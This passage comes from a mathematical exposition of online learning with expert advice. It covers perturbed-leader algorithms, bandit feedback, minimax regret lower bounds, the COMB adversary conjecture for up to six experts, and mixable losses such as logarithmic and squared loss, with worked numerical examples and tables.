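The expected value of $p_b$ is $1/\varepsilon$. To bound the largest draw, first rescale the noise to have mean 1. The probability that the largest of $N$ draws exceeds $x$ is at most 1, and also at most $Ne^{-x}$, since each draw exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. The second limit is the smaller one once $x$ passes $\ln N$, so the expected largest draw is at most

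$$\int_0^{\ln N}1\,dx+\int_{\ln N}^{\infty}Ne^{-x}\,dx=\ln N+1.$$

At the original scale this is $(1+\ln N)/\varepsilon$. Subtracting $E[p_b]$ removes the 1, which leaves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E[L_T]\le L^*+\frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The logarithm measures how far the largest of $N$ draws is likely to exceed an ordinary one. When the draws have mean 1, the largest of ten averages 2.9, and the largest of a thousand averages only 7.5. If the best of ten experts has a total loss of 1,000, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a regret bound of 101, compared with 70 for Hedge.

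### Changing the decision less often

Running the offline routine in every round can waste computation, and switching decisions may carry a penalty. Kalai and Vempala's lazy version has the same expected loss as FPL($\varepsilon$) but rarely changes its decision.

Before play starts, the lazy player places a lattice at random in $n$-dimensional space, with its points spaced $1/\varepsilon$ apart along each axis. Under FPL, the noisy totals in each round are a random point in a cube with sides of length $1/\varepsilon$, whose lowest corner is at the true totals. This cube always contains exactly one lattice point, which the lazy player uses as the noisy totals. Since the lattice's position is random, this point is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, just as under FPL.

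New losses move the cube a little each round. As long as the same lattice point stays inside, the player keeps the same decision and doesn't need the routine. The point drops out with probability at most $\varepsilon A$ per round, and the best $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so the player changes decision only about $\sqrt T$ times, up to a factor that depends on the problem. In the grid network, a million packets require at most about 41,000 route calculations on average.

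Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to binary search trees, which store items so that a computer can find each one with a few comparisons. Frequently used items should be near the top, but computing the best tree for $n$ items takes about $n^2$ steps, too many to repeat before every lookup. The lazy player rebuilds the tree only when some item's count reaches a threshold, and then raises that threshold by a fixed amount. With 100 items and 100 million lookups, the player rebuilds the tree about 100,000 times. On average, a lookup takes at most 0.2 more comparisons than it would with the best fixed tree.

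The lazy version's guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary. An adaptive one could gradually work out where the lattice lies.

### What an offline routine can't do

Some problems have no known fast routine that finds the exact optimum, but do have one that finds a decision with at most $\alpha$ times the smallest loss. Kalai and Vempala's general proof does not guarantee that a player using such a routine would have a loss close to $\alpha L^*$. Like Hannan's, the proof starts from an imaginary player who sees one round ahead, and that player can do badly with an approximate routine.

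Suppose there are ten experts, $\alpha=2$, and every expert loses 1 in round 1. Then one expert loses 1 in each round, starting with expert 1 in round 2 and ending with expert 9 in round 10. From round 2 on, the smallest total is always 1, and the expert who has just lost has a total of 2, so the routine may return that expert every time. The imaginary player then loses 10, although expert 10 has lost only 1. An exact routine would have kept the loss to 1. If each round is repeated many times, the noise becomes too small to help, so a real perturbed leader can do almost as badly.

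In general, Kalai and Vempala can guarantee only that the loss is at most $\alpha^T$ times the best loss. Even for $\alpha=1.01$, this factor is about 21,000 after 1,000 rounds. Two kinds of routine avoid this growth. If the routine can come as close to the optimum as the user likes, the player can set $\alpha$ to about $1+\varepsilon/(6T)$. If the routine is instead accurate entry by entry, the player's expected loss is at most $\alpha$ times what it would be with an exact routine. In the routing example, such a routine uses each link on average at most $\alpha$ times as much as the exact solution would.

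Even an exact routine gives only a limited speedup if the losses lack linear structure. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider $N$ experts with arbitrary losses. In one step, the player can either look up a single loss or find the best expert for any mixture of past outcomes. Their algorithm reduces the average regret to $\delta$ in a total time of about $\sqrt N/\delta^2$, compared with about $N/\delta^2$ for exponential weights. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors.

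For 138 billion unrelated experts, $\sqrt N$ is about 371,000, which is manageable. For $2^{100}$ experts, it is about $10^{15}$. If the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution, about $\log N$ examples would be enough with the same routine. The grid network avoids the obstacle because 840 numbers determine the losses of all its routes. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) adds that Hazan and Koren's result bounds total running time from below, so it doesn't show how many times a player must call the routine.

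The problem is easier when the opponent can't concentrate the next case on a few carefully chosen possibilities. In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), Voitovych and Block require each case to come from a distribution whose density is at most a fixed multiple of some base distribution's. They give the first algorithm for this setting that needs only an offline routine and achieves vanishing average regret without knowing the base distribution or assuming that any rule predicts perfectly.

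Randomness may also affect how low a player can keep regret with a given number of calls. Sinha (2026), in *Online Frank-Wolfe Cannot Beat $T^{3/4}$*, studies deterministic players who may choose any mixture of decisions and can call an exact linear routine a fixed number of times per round. For each such player, some problem forces a regret of order $T^{3/4}$. With one call per round and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 841 when losses and distances have unit scale. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's $\sqrt T$ bound because their player randomises and their constants can grow with the number of dimensions, which is about $2T$ in Sinha's example. Sinha leaves open whether a randomised player could beat $T^{3/4}$ with a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension.

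### Learning only from the chosen action

So far, the sender has learned the delay on every link after each packet. A real sender may learn only the delays on the links the packet crossed. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback, after the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines.

The usual remedy is to estimate the missing losses. Suppose the player has probability $q$ of using a link. If the player uses it and observes a delay of $\ell$, the estimate is $\ell/q$, and otherwise the estimate is 0. For example, with $q=0.2$ and a delay of 0.6, the estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so it averages to the true delay of 0.6. The player then perturbs the estimated totals instead of the true ones.

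Hedge computes its probabilities explicitly, but a perturbed leader only draws noise and runs a routine, and the probability $q$ that it chooses a given link usually has no simple formula. Neu and Bartók solved this in *Importance weighting without importance weights* (2015) with geometric resampling. After observing a link's delay, the player keeps drawing fresh noise and rerunning the routine until it selects that link again. The number of tries has mean $1/q$, so the player multiplies the delay by that number instead of dividing by $q$.

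A link with a small $q$ takes many reruns, but the player seldom uses such a link, so the average is at most $n$ reruns per round, or 840 in the grid network. Neu and Bartók also cap the number of reruns, which introduces a small bias.

Neu and Valko use the same principle when links break down at random and the player sees the delays on all working links. They multiply each observed delay by the number of rounds until the link next works. The player does this by reusing a link's last observed delay in each round that the link is broken.

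### Noise with heavy tails

In the basic bandit problem with $N$ actions, the smallest regret that a player can guarantee over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{NT}$. Until 2023, the best bound for perturbed leaders had an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$. Honda, Ito and Tsuchiya removed it by using heavy-tailed noise, in which very large draws are much more common than under an exponential distribution.

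Heavy tails help because the player keeps trying actions that have fallen behind. Suppose there are two actions, one trailing by 10, and the noise has mean 1. The player tries the trailing action about once in 44,000 rounds with exponential noise, but about once in 138 rounds with a Pareto-type distribution whose tail falls like $1/x^2$. When the player does pick a rarely tried action, its loss estimate is very large and can distort the totals.

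Lee, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, extended the result to a broad family of noise that can be negative as well as positive. The player's regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$ against an adversary, and of order $\log T$ if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one action is best. The player doesn't need to know which case applies. The proof requires the noise to have a much lighter tail on the negative side than on the positive side. For equally heavy tails, they could prove the result only for two actions, and they found an example with more actions in which the standard argument fails.

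Several papers from 2026 give similar double guarantees in other settings:

- Lee, Honda and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader*, cover Pareto noise whose tail falls like $1/x^a$ for any $a>1$, where earlier proofs needed $a=2$. They adjust the amount of noise using simple upper limits on the unknown probabilities. They also cover bandit problems in which experts recommend actions.
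- Kim, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits*, let the player use one action and observe another, as when a radio transmits on one channel and listens to a second. Their method needs no resampling, because a formula gives the probability of observing each action. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$ against an adversary and stops growing when the losses are random.
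- Chen and Honda (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Matroid Semi-Bandit Problems*, treat problems such as choosing links that connect every node of a network without forming a loop. If each choice uses $k$ of the $n$ links, the regret against an adversary is of order $\sqrt{knT}$, the best possible. Earlier methods with a double guarantee had no known implementation that runs in polynomial time.
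- Lee and Yoo (2026), in *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits*, study problems in which some actions reveal their losses only when the player picks certain other actions. The regret against an adversary is then of order $T^{2/3}$, which is unavoidable here, and the computing time per round is only about $N\log N$.

### When only the total loss is known

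Suppose the sender learns only a packet's total travel time. This is a linear bandit problem, and the player has to work out from one number how much each entry of the loss vector contributed. If the player chooses a random decision $a$ and observes $y\cdot a$, where $y$ is the unknown loss vector, the standard estimate is

$$\hat y=Q^{-1}a\,(y\cdot a),\qquad Q=E[aa^{\mathsf T}].$$

The estimate's expected value is $Q^{-1}E[aa^{\mathsf T}]\,y=y$. For example, let $y=(0.3,0.1)$, and let the player choose one of the four decisions $(\pm1,\pm1)$ with equal probability. Then $Q$ is the identity matrix. The decisions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give the estimate $(0.4,0.4)$, and the other two give $(0.2,-0.2)$. The average is $(0.3,0.1)$, although no single observation reveals the two entries separately.

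Perturbed-leader algorithms for linear bandits date from 2004, but their regret bounds for general decision sets grew like $T^{2/3}$. Lévy, Valeau and colleagues (2025) proved a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$ in $d$ dimensions for two special sets, the cube and the ball, in *Self-Concordant Perturbations for Linear Bandits*. On the cube, this rate is the best possible apart from the logarithmic factor.

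Wei (2026), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*, proved the first $\sqrt T$ bound for general sets. Wei shows that the usual proof can't work with any fixed noise distribution on some sets, because the right amount of noise depends on how close together the competing decisions are. In Wei's algorithm the noise is normally distributed, with a covariance matrix that grows with the past loss estimates:

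$$\lambda I+\sum_{\tau<t}\hat y_\tau\hat y_\tau^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the initial amount of noise. Estimates tend to be largest in directions where the competing decisions are close together, so the noise grows fastest there. Wei credits OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with proposing this noise.

With only an offline routine, the method's regret is of order $d^{5/4}\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. The routes in the grid network span 400 dimensions. If we rescale the losses so that a whole route loses at most 1, and also ignore constants, this bound falls below $T$ after about 3.2 million packets. An earlier bound of order $dT^{2/3}$ does so only after 64 million. However, the resampling makes the total computing time grow like $T^{3/2}$. Wei leaves open whether a method that uses only an offline routine can keep the $\sqrt T$ regret with total computing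 time proportional to $T$.

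## The least regret an adversary can force

Hedge keeps its regret below $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln N}$ on every sequence. To find out whether a better forecaster could guarantee much less, we need a lower bound. We can prove one by finding a way of choosing the losses that gives every forecaster a large regret.

### Experts who toss coins

An adversary can force regret by choosing losses at random. Suppose that in each round every expert tosses a separate fair coin and loses 1 on tails and 0 on heads. Past tosses contain no information about future ones, so whichever expert the forecaster follows, the expected loss is ½ per round and $T/2$ in total. Regret compares this with the loss of the expert who turns out to be luckiest, which is less than $T/2$ on average.

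Each expert's total loss has mean $T/2$ and standard deviation $\tfrac12\sqrt T$. For large $T$ the total is nearly normal, so the probability that a given expert does better than $T/2$ by at least $a$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-a^2/2}$. About $Ne^{-a^2/2}$ of the $N$ experts do that well. The luckiest one is therefore likely to be near the value of $a$ at which this number is 1, which is $a=\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about

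$$\tfrac12\sqrt T\cdot\sqrt{2\ln N}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}.$$

This is the forecaster's average regret over all the random losses, so at least one sequence of losses gives a regret at least this large. It equals Hedge's upper bound. In the rain game, the adversary can produce these losses by having each expert toss a coin to choose between forecasting "rain" and "dry" with certainty. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used such experts to prove that no algorithm can improve on the constant ½ when $N$ and $T$ are both large.

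The two bounds approach each other slowly as the number of experts grows. The table compares them over 10,000 rounds.

| Experts | Average regret with coin-tossing experts | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 |
| 10 | 77 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 |
| 1,000,000 | 243 | 263 |

The number of rounds also has to be large compared with $\ln N$. With 2,000 experts and only ten rounds, the formula gives 6.2, but a forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every day has a regret of at most 5.

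Coin-tossing experts are hard to compete with because they disagree so often. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (1998) gives a contrasting example of two experts who disagree only on the first day. The smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee against them is ½, however long the game lasts.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also give an exact formula for experts who fix all their forecasts before the game and show them to the forecaster. The smallest regret the forecaster can guarantee is $T/2$ minus the loss of the best expert on each sequence of weather, averaged over all $2^T$ sequences. If A and B had fixed their forecasts this way in the earlier six-day example, the formula would give 0.39. A forecaster who always averages A and B has a larger regret, 1.1, if it rains on all six days.

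### Cover's binary sequences

Thomas Cover solved the first game of this kind in 1965. The two experts are "always rain" and "always dry", so the better one's advantage over $T/2$ is half the difference between the numbers of rainy and dry days. The smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee is the average of this advantage over $T$ tosses of a fair coin, which is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}}\approx0.40\sqrt T.$$

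For 100 days it is 3.98, and for 10,000 days it is 39.9, about two thirds of Hedge's bound.

The optimal forecast follows from Cover's theorem on achievable error rates, described earlier. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) explains how to compute it. The forecaster imagines that a fair coin toss will decide the weather on each day after today. In Cover's game, today's forecast is the probability that rain has the majority among all the other days, past and imagined, plus half the probability of a tie.

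Suppose the game lasts 100 days and rain leads by 33 days to 27. Today is day 61, so 39 days remain after today. The forecaster announces an 83 per cent chance of rain. If rain had the same six-day lead with only nine days left after today, the forecast would be 98 per cent.

In Cover's method, a forecaster who must say "rain" or "dry" tosses a coin for each remaining day and predicts whichever outcome is more common among the past days and the tosses combined. This is another way of following a perturbed leader, because the tosses add noise to the record. Hannan's noise grows as the record gets longer, while Cover's shrinks as fewer days remain, so Cover's forecaster has to know the total number of days, $T$.

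Cover's forecaster also has the same regret on every sequence. Over 100 days, its expected number of errors is 3.98 more than the better expert's, whether rainy and dry days alternate or it rains every day. Hannan's strategy has higher regret on the alternating sequence but lower regret if it always rains, so a forecaster who expects the weather to be easy to predict may prefer it despite its weaker guarantee.

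Human opponents are often easier to predict than a worst-case adversary. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe machines that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the 1950s to play matching pennies, in which one player tries to guess which of two options the other has chosen. By some accounts, the machines guessed untrained players' choices correctly more than half the time, because people can't produce truly random sequences.

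### Regret comes from ties

In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) studied optimal play when the adversary can choose every expert's result in each round. They count gains instead of losses, which doesn't change the regret. An expert gains 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong.

They showed that an optimal adversary can always give every expert the same expected gain in each round. Every forecaster then has the same expected total, and the expected regret is the expected gap between the highest total and the average total. If one expert is alone in the lead, the leader's total and the average total rise by the same expected amount, so the expected gap doesn't change. The expected gap grows only in rounds that start with a tie for first place, because the highest total then rises if any of the tied experts gains. The adversary therefore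 tries to produce ties for first place as often as possible.

With two experts, the adversary should toss a coin each round to decide which gains 1 and which gains 0. Each round that starts with a tie adds 1 to the highest total and ½ to the average of the two totals, so it adds ½ to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, about 80 start with a tie, counting the first, so the regret is about 40. If the adversary tosses a separate coin for each expert, both gain the same amount in half of the rounds, and the regret is about 28.

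The forecaster's best reply is to follow each expert with the probability that this expert would finish first if the adversary continued in the same way. Gravin and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal for two and three experts, even if the adversary then changes its behavior. They also proved that neither Hedge nor any mixture of Hedge strategies with different learning rates is optimal.

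### Games that stop at a random time

If both players know $T$, the best choice depends on how many rounds are left. Gravin and colleagues therefore also studied a game that stops at each round with probability $\delta$, so it lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds on average. The expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so the players need to consider only the experts' totals.

For two experts, the optimal rule is short. If one expert is $d$ points behind, the forecaster follows that expert with probability

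$$\tfrac12\,\xi^{d},\qquad \xi\approx1-\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

When $\delta$ is 1 in 10,000, an expert who is 50 points behind still has a 25 per cent chance of being followed. The regret is about $\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\delta}}$, or 35, compared with 40 in a game of exactly 10,000 rounds. The regret is smaller because it grows like the square root of the game's length, and the average of a square root is less than the square root of the average. For long games that stop at random, this multiplies the regret by $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.886$.

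### The COMB conjecture

A string of ones and zeros can describe an adversary who ranks the experts by their totals and splits them into two groups. The first digit is for the leader, the second for the runner-up, and so on. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the experts marked 1 or those marked 0 gain a point. Swapping the ones and zeros gives the same strategy.

The optimal pattern for two experts is 10. For three, Gravin and colleagues found that 100, which sets the leader against the other two, is optimal when $\delta$ is small. The pattern 101, which groups the last expert with the leader, is equally good.

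For more experts, they computed optimal play by working backwards from the end of the game. With four experts, the adversary's exact best choice already depends on the sizes of the gaps between the totals as well as on their order. But the results suggested that a simple strategy might be optimal to leading order in long games, in which a coin toss advances either all the odd ranks or all the even ones. They named it COMB because its pattern alternates like the teeth of a comb, 1010 for four experts and 10101 for five.

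Gravin and colleagues conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for every number of experts. Like any pattern that starts with 10, COMB always moves the leader and the runner-up in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes in every round. The lower ranks also matter because an expert in third or fourth place may later challenge for the lead, but it isn't obvious how the adversary should move them.

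### From a game to a differential equation

Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn found a way to analyse long games without following them round by round. They treated each round as a small step in a numerical calculation and found the differential equation that the calculation approximates. Numerical analysts often do the reverse, replacing a differential equation with a calculation in small steps.

The two-expert game shows how this works. Measure regret in units of $1/\sqrt\delta$ points, so that a gain of one point becomes a small step $h=\sqrt\delta$. Let $f(x)$ be the expected final regret under optimal play when the player is $x$ behind one expert and level with the other. With probability $\delta$ the game stops and the regret is $x$. Otherwise, one of the experts gains $h$, and the lead becomes $x+h$ or $x-h$ with equal probability. When the trailing expert gains, both experts are further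 ahead of the player than the new lead shows. This adds $h/2$ on average, but the player's own expected gain cancels it. Therefore

$$f(x)=\delta x+(1-\delta)\,\frac{f(x+h)+f(x-h)}{2}.$$

The average on the right is approximately $f(x)+\tfrac12h^2f''(x)$, and $h^2=\delta$. Dividing by $\delta$ and letting it shrink to zero gives

$$f(x)-\tfrac12f''(x)=x.$$

Two conditions determine the solution. When the experts are level, the player should follow each with probability ½, which means that $f'(0)=\tfrac12$. And $f$ can't grow exponentially, because the expected regret is never far above the current lead. The solution is

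$$f(x)=x+\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,e^{-\sqrt2\,x}.$$

At $x=0$ this is $\sqrt2/4$, which in ordinary units is a regret of $\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt\delta}=\frac1{2\sqrt{2\delta}}$. The player should follow the leader with probability equal to the slope $f'(x)$, which agrees with the rule of Gravin and colleagues.

With $N$ experts, the expected final regret $u$ depends on the player's regret $x_i$ to each expert. The equation becomes

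$$u-\tfrac12\max_{v}D_v^2u=\max_i x_i,$$

where $v$ runs over all patterns of zeros and ones. The term $D_v^2u$ is the curvature of $u$ in the direction in which the regrets to the experts marked 1 all rise together. The player's choice cancels the first-order effect of the adversary's move, so only the curvature is left, and the adversary's best pattern is the one with the most curvature at the current position. To prove that one pattern is optimal throughout the game, it is enough to solve the equation and show that this pattern attains the maximum at every position.

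### Where COMB fails

In *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019) solved the equation for four experts and proved that COMB is asymptotically optimal in that case. The pattern 1001, which sets the two middle experts against the other two, is equally good.

*Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (Chase, 2019) used computer calculations to compare COMB with the pattern 10100 for five experts. The two differ only in the last-ranked expert, who moves with the leader under COMB and with the runner-up under 10100. The calculations gave strong evidence that COMB isn't optimal. Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir later solved the equation numerically for up to ten experts, and their results also suggested that COMB isn't optimal for five or more.

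The exact solution for five experts came in September 2026. Calder and Drenska (2026) proved in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* that the pattern 10100 has the most curvature at every position. COMB matches it only when the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied. Their proof reduces the comparison between patterns to 21 inequalities, which they settled with exact computer calculations and checked in the proof assistant Lean. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026) independently found the same solution with a more probabilistic method in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*. Calder and Drenska (2026) extended the result to games of known length in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*.

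No other pattern is optimal everywhere for five experts, and with six or more there is none at all. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, proved both results. For six experts, the argument has three steps:

1. If the sixth expert falls far behind, the game is almost a five-expert game. The first five digits of an optimal pattern must therefore be 10100.
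2. If the leader is far ahead of everyone else, an optimal pattern can advance at most one other expert with the leader. The third expert already fills that place, so the last digit must be 0.
3. The only remaining candidate is 101000. If it were optimal everywhere, the value would have to curve more than the equation allows at positions where the top three experts are level and far ahead of the others.

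The adversary can't avoid this result by drawing a pattern at random from a fixed list in each round or, in games of known length, by changing the pattern according to the number of rounds left. With six or more experts, an optimal adversary has to consider how far apart the experts are.

These results don't quite refute the original conjecture, which concerns games that start with all the experts tied, a position where COMB is one of the optimal patterns. A refutation must also show that play moves away from such ties often enough to lower the total regret noticeably. Calder and Drenska have announced a proof of this for five or more experts, but their paper was still in preparation in November 2026.

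### Known values and open questions

The table lists the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee when all the experts start tied. In the game with random stopping, the regret is the constant in the third column divided by $\sqrt\delta$, to leading order as $\delta$ shrinks. The last two columns are for a game of exactly 10,000 rounds.

| Experts | Optimal patterns | Constant for random stopping | Smallest regret, 10,000 rounds | Hedge's bound, 10,000 rounds |
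|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | $\sqrt2/4\approx0.354$ | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 100, 101 | $\sqrt2/3\approx0.471$ | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 1001, 1010 | $\pi/(4\sqrt2)\approx0.555$ | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 10100 | $45\pi^2/(512\sqrt2)\approx0.613$ | 69 | 90 |

When the number of rounds $T$ is known, the smallest regret is the constant times $(2/\sqrt\pi)\sqrt T\approx1.128\sqrt T$. Hedge's bound is 48 per cent above this minimum with two experts and 30 per cent above it with five.

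Nobody has found the exact constant for six experts. Kobzar, Kohn and Wang gave a lower bound of 0.615, and Calder and Drenska proved an upper bound of 0.706, improving on the previous best of 0.791. As the number of experts $N$ grows, the ratio of the constant to $\sqrt{\pi\ln N/8}$ tends to 1.

The form of the optimal adversary for six or more experts is also unknown, as is whether the solution of the equation always has a continuous second derivative. The factor $2/\sqrt\pi$ between the two games is exact with up to five experts, because one pattern is optimal for games of every length. It is not known to be exact with six or more, because an adversary who knows the length can plan for it, while one who faces random stopping needs a single plan for all lengths. The factor is therefore at least $2/\sqrt\pi$ but could be larger.

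## Regret when forecasts are scored as probabilities

The coin-tossing experts who force a regret of order $\sqrt T$ cannot do so under squared loss, which is $(p-y)^2$ for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$. If ten experts each announce 0 or 1 at random every day, the luckiest loses about 4,923 over 10,000 days. A forecaster who announces 0.5 every day loses 0.25 per day, or 2,500 in total, about half as much as the luckiest expert.

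The advantage comes from averaging. Give expert $i$ a share $w_i$ of the weight and let $\bar f$ be the weighted average of the forecasts $f_i$. Then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\sum_iw_i(f_i-y)^2-\sum_iw_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The first sum is the expected loss from picking one expert at random. Announcing the average forecast reduces that loss by the second sum, which grows with the experts' disagreement. Under absolute loss, averaging does not reduce the expected loss, because the average forecast's loss equals the average of the experts' losses.

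A forecaster who can announce a probability such as 0.6 therefore gains nothing by choosing at random under either loss. An opponent who knows the forecast is 0.6 can cause a squared loss of 0.36, but can't make the forecast completely wrong, as they could if it were simply "rain". Under both squared and logarithmic loss, the regret to the best of $N$ experts need not grow with the number of rounds.

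### The Bayesian mixture

Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred loses $-\ln q$. This is 0.51 for $q=0.6$ and 2.3 for $q=0.1$, and it has no upper limit. Let $q_{i,t}$ be the probability that expert $i$ gave to the outcome of day $t$. The expert's total loss is

$$L_{i,T}=-\ln\left(q_{i,1}q_{i,2}\cdots q_{i,T}\right).$$

The Bayesian mixture starts each expert with a weight of 1. On each day $t$, its forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, and expert $i$'s weight is then multiplied by $q_{i,t}$. After $t$ days, that weight is $e^{-L_{i,t}}$, so the mixture is exponential weights with $\eta=1$.

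To bound its regret, let $W_t$ be the total weight after day $t$. The probability that the mixture gives to the outcome of day $t$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-L_{i,t-1}}q_{i,t}}{\sum_i e^{-L_{i,t-1}}}=\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}.$$

When we multiply these ratios over all days, everything cancels except $W_T/W_0$, and $W_0=N$. The mixture's total loss is therefore exactly

$$L_T=-\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Ne^{-L_{i,T}}\right)\le\min_iL_{i,T}+\ln N,$$

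because the sum is at least as large as its largest term.

The table runs the mixture on the six-day example with experts A and B.

| Day | A | B | A's share of the weight | Mixture's forecast | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.600 | rain | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | dry | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.660 | rain | 0.660 |
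| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.545 | 0.418 | rain | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.783 | 0.257 | dry | 0.743 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.747 | rain | 0.747 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 0.0460, the average of A's product, 0.0726, and B's, 0.0194. The losses are 3.08 for the mixture and 2.62 for A, so the regret is 0.46, below the bound of $\ln2=0.69$. If the six days repeated forever, the regret would approach 0.69 and never exceed it.

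No forecaster can guarantee regret below $\ln N$ in general. Suppose there are eight experts and three days, and each expert is certain of a different one of the eight possible weather sequences. Whichever sequence occurs, one expert has no loss. If a fair coin decides the weather each day, any forecaster's expected loss is at least $\ln 2$ per day, or $\ln 8$ in total. So for at least one sequence, the forecaster's loss, and therefore its regret, is at least $\ln 8$.

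### A prior without a belief

A Bayesian would read the equal starting weights as a prior, a belief that each expert is equally likely to be the true source of the weather. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, study the version of the problem in which Nature picks one distribution from a family according to the prior and the data are independent draws from it. They write the Bayesian forecasts as the same ratios of successive totals and show that these forecasts minimize expected loss, averaged over Nature's choice.

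The bound of $\ln N$ holds on every sequence, even if all the experts are wrong about how the weather arises, because its proof only rearranges products. If the starting weights $\pi_i$ add up to 1, the same steps bound the regret to expert $i$ by $\ln(1/\pi_i)$. With 1,000 experts and equal weights, the bound is 6.9 for each of them. A forecaster who gives half the weight to one trusted expert and divides the rest equally has a bound of 0.69 for that expert and 7.6 for each of the others, so if the trust is misplaced, the bound is only 0.69 higher than with equal weights. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) puts the word "prior" in quotation marks when describing such starting weights.

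### Mixable losses

The proof works for logarithmic loss because $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is a probability, and the average of several probabilities is itself a probability that the forecaster can announce. Vovk's aggregating algorithm extends the idea to other losses. It keeps the weights $e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, and each day it works as follows:

1. Turn the weights into shares $w_i$ that add up to 1.
2. For each possible outcome $y$, compute

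$$G(y)=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_iw_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(f_i,y)}.$$

3. Announce a forecast $p$ with $\ell(p,y)\le G(y)$ for both outcomes.
4. When the outcome appears, update the weights.

A loss is $\eta$-mixable if step 3 is always possible, whatever the experts' forecasts and weights, and mixable if this is true for some $\eta>0$. In each round the total weight changes by the factor $e^{-\eta G(y_t)}$, which is at most $e^{-\eta\,\ell(p_t,y_t)}$. Multiplying over all rounds gives

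$$L_T\le\min_iL_{i,T}+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

The proof of Hedge's regret bound adds a term of $\eta^2/8$ in each round, which is why the bound grows with $T$. This term disappears when the loss is mixable.

For squared loss with binary outcomes, the largest possible $\eta$ is 2. To see why, plot the point $\left(e^{-\eta p^2},\,e^{-\eta(1-p)^2}\right)$ for every forecast $p$. Step 3 is always possible if this curve bulges away from the origin, because then no average of its points lies outside it. The curve's slope is

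$$-\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{\eta(2p-1)}.$$

The curve runs from right to left as $p$ increases, so it bulges outwards if it keeps getting less steep. The logarithm of the steepness changes at the rate $2\eta-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which is never positive if $\eta\le\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}$ for every $p$. The right-hand side is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals 2, so the curve bulges outwards if $\eta\le 2$.

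On the first day of the six-day example, A says 0.8 and B says 0.4. With $\eta=2$ and equal weights, $G$ is 0.175 for rain and 0.344 for dry. The forecast

$$p=\frac{1+G(0)-G(1)}{2}=0.585$$

loses 0.172 if it rains and 0.342 if it doesn't, so it meets both limits. It is slightly closer to one half than the plain average of 0.6.

Absolute loss fails the test for every $\eta$. If two equally weighted experts predict 0 and 1, $G$ is the same for both outcomes and less than one half, but every forecast incurs a loss of at least one half on one of the outcomes.

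| Loss | Largest $\eta$ | Regret bound | Ten experts, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | $\ln N$ | 2.3 |
| Squared | 2 | $\tfrac12\ln N$ | 1.15 |
| Absolute | none | $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln N}$ (Hedge) | 107 |

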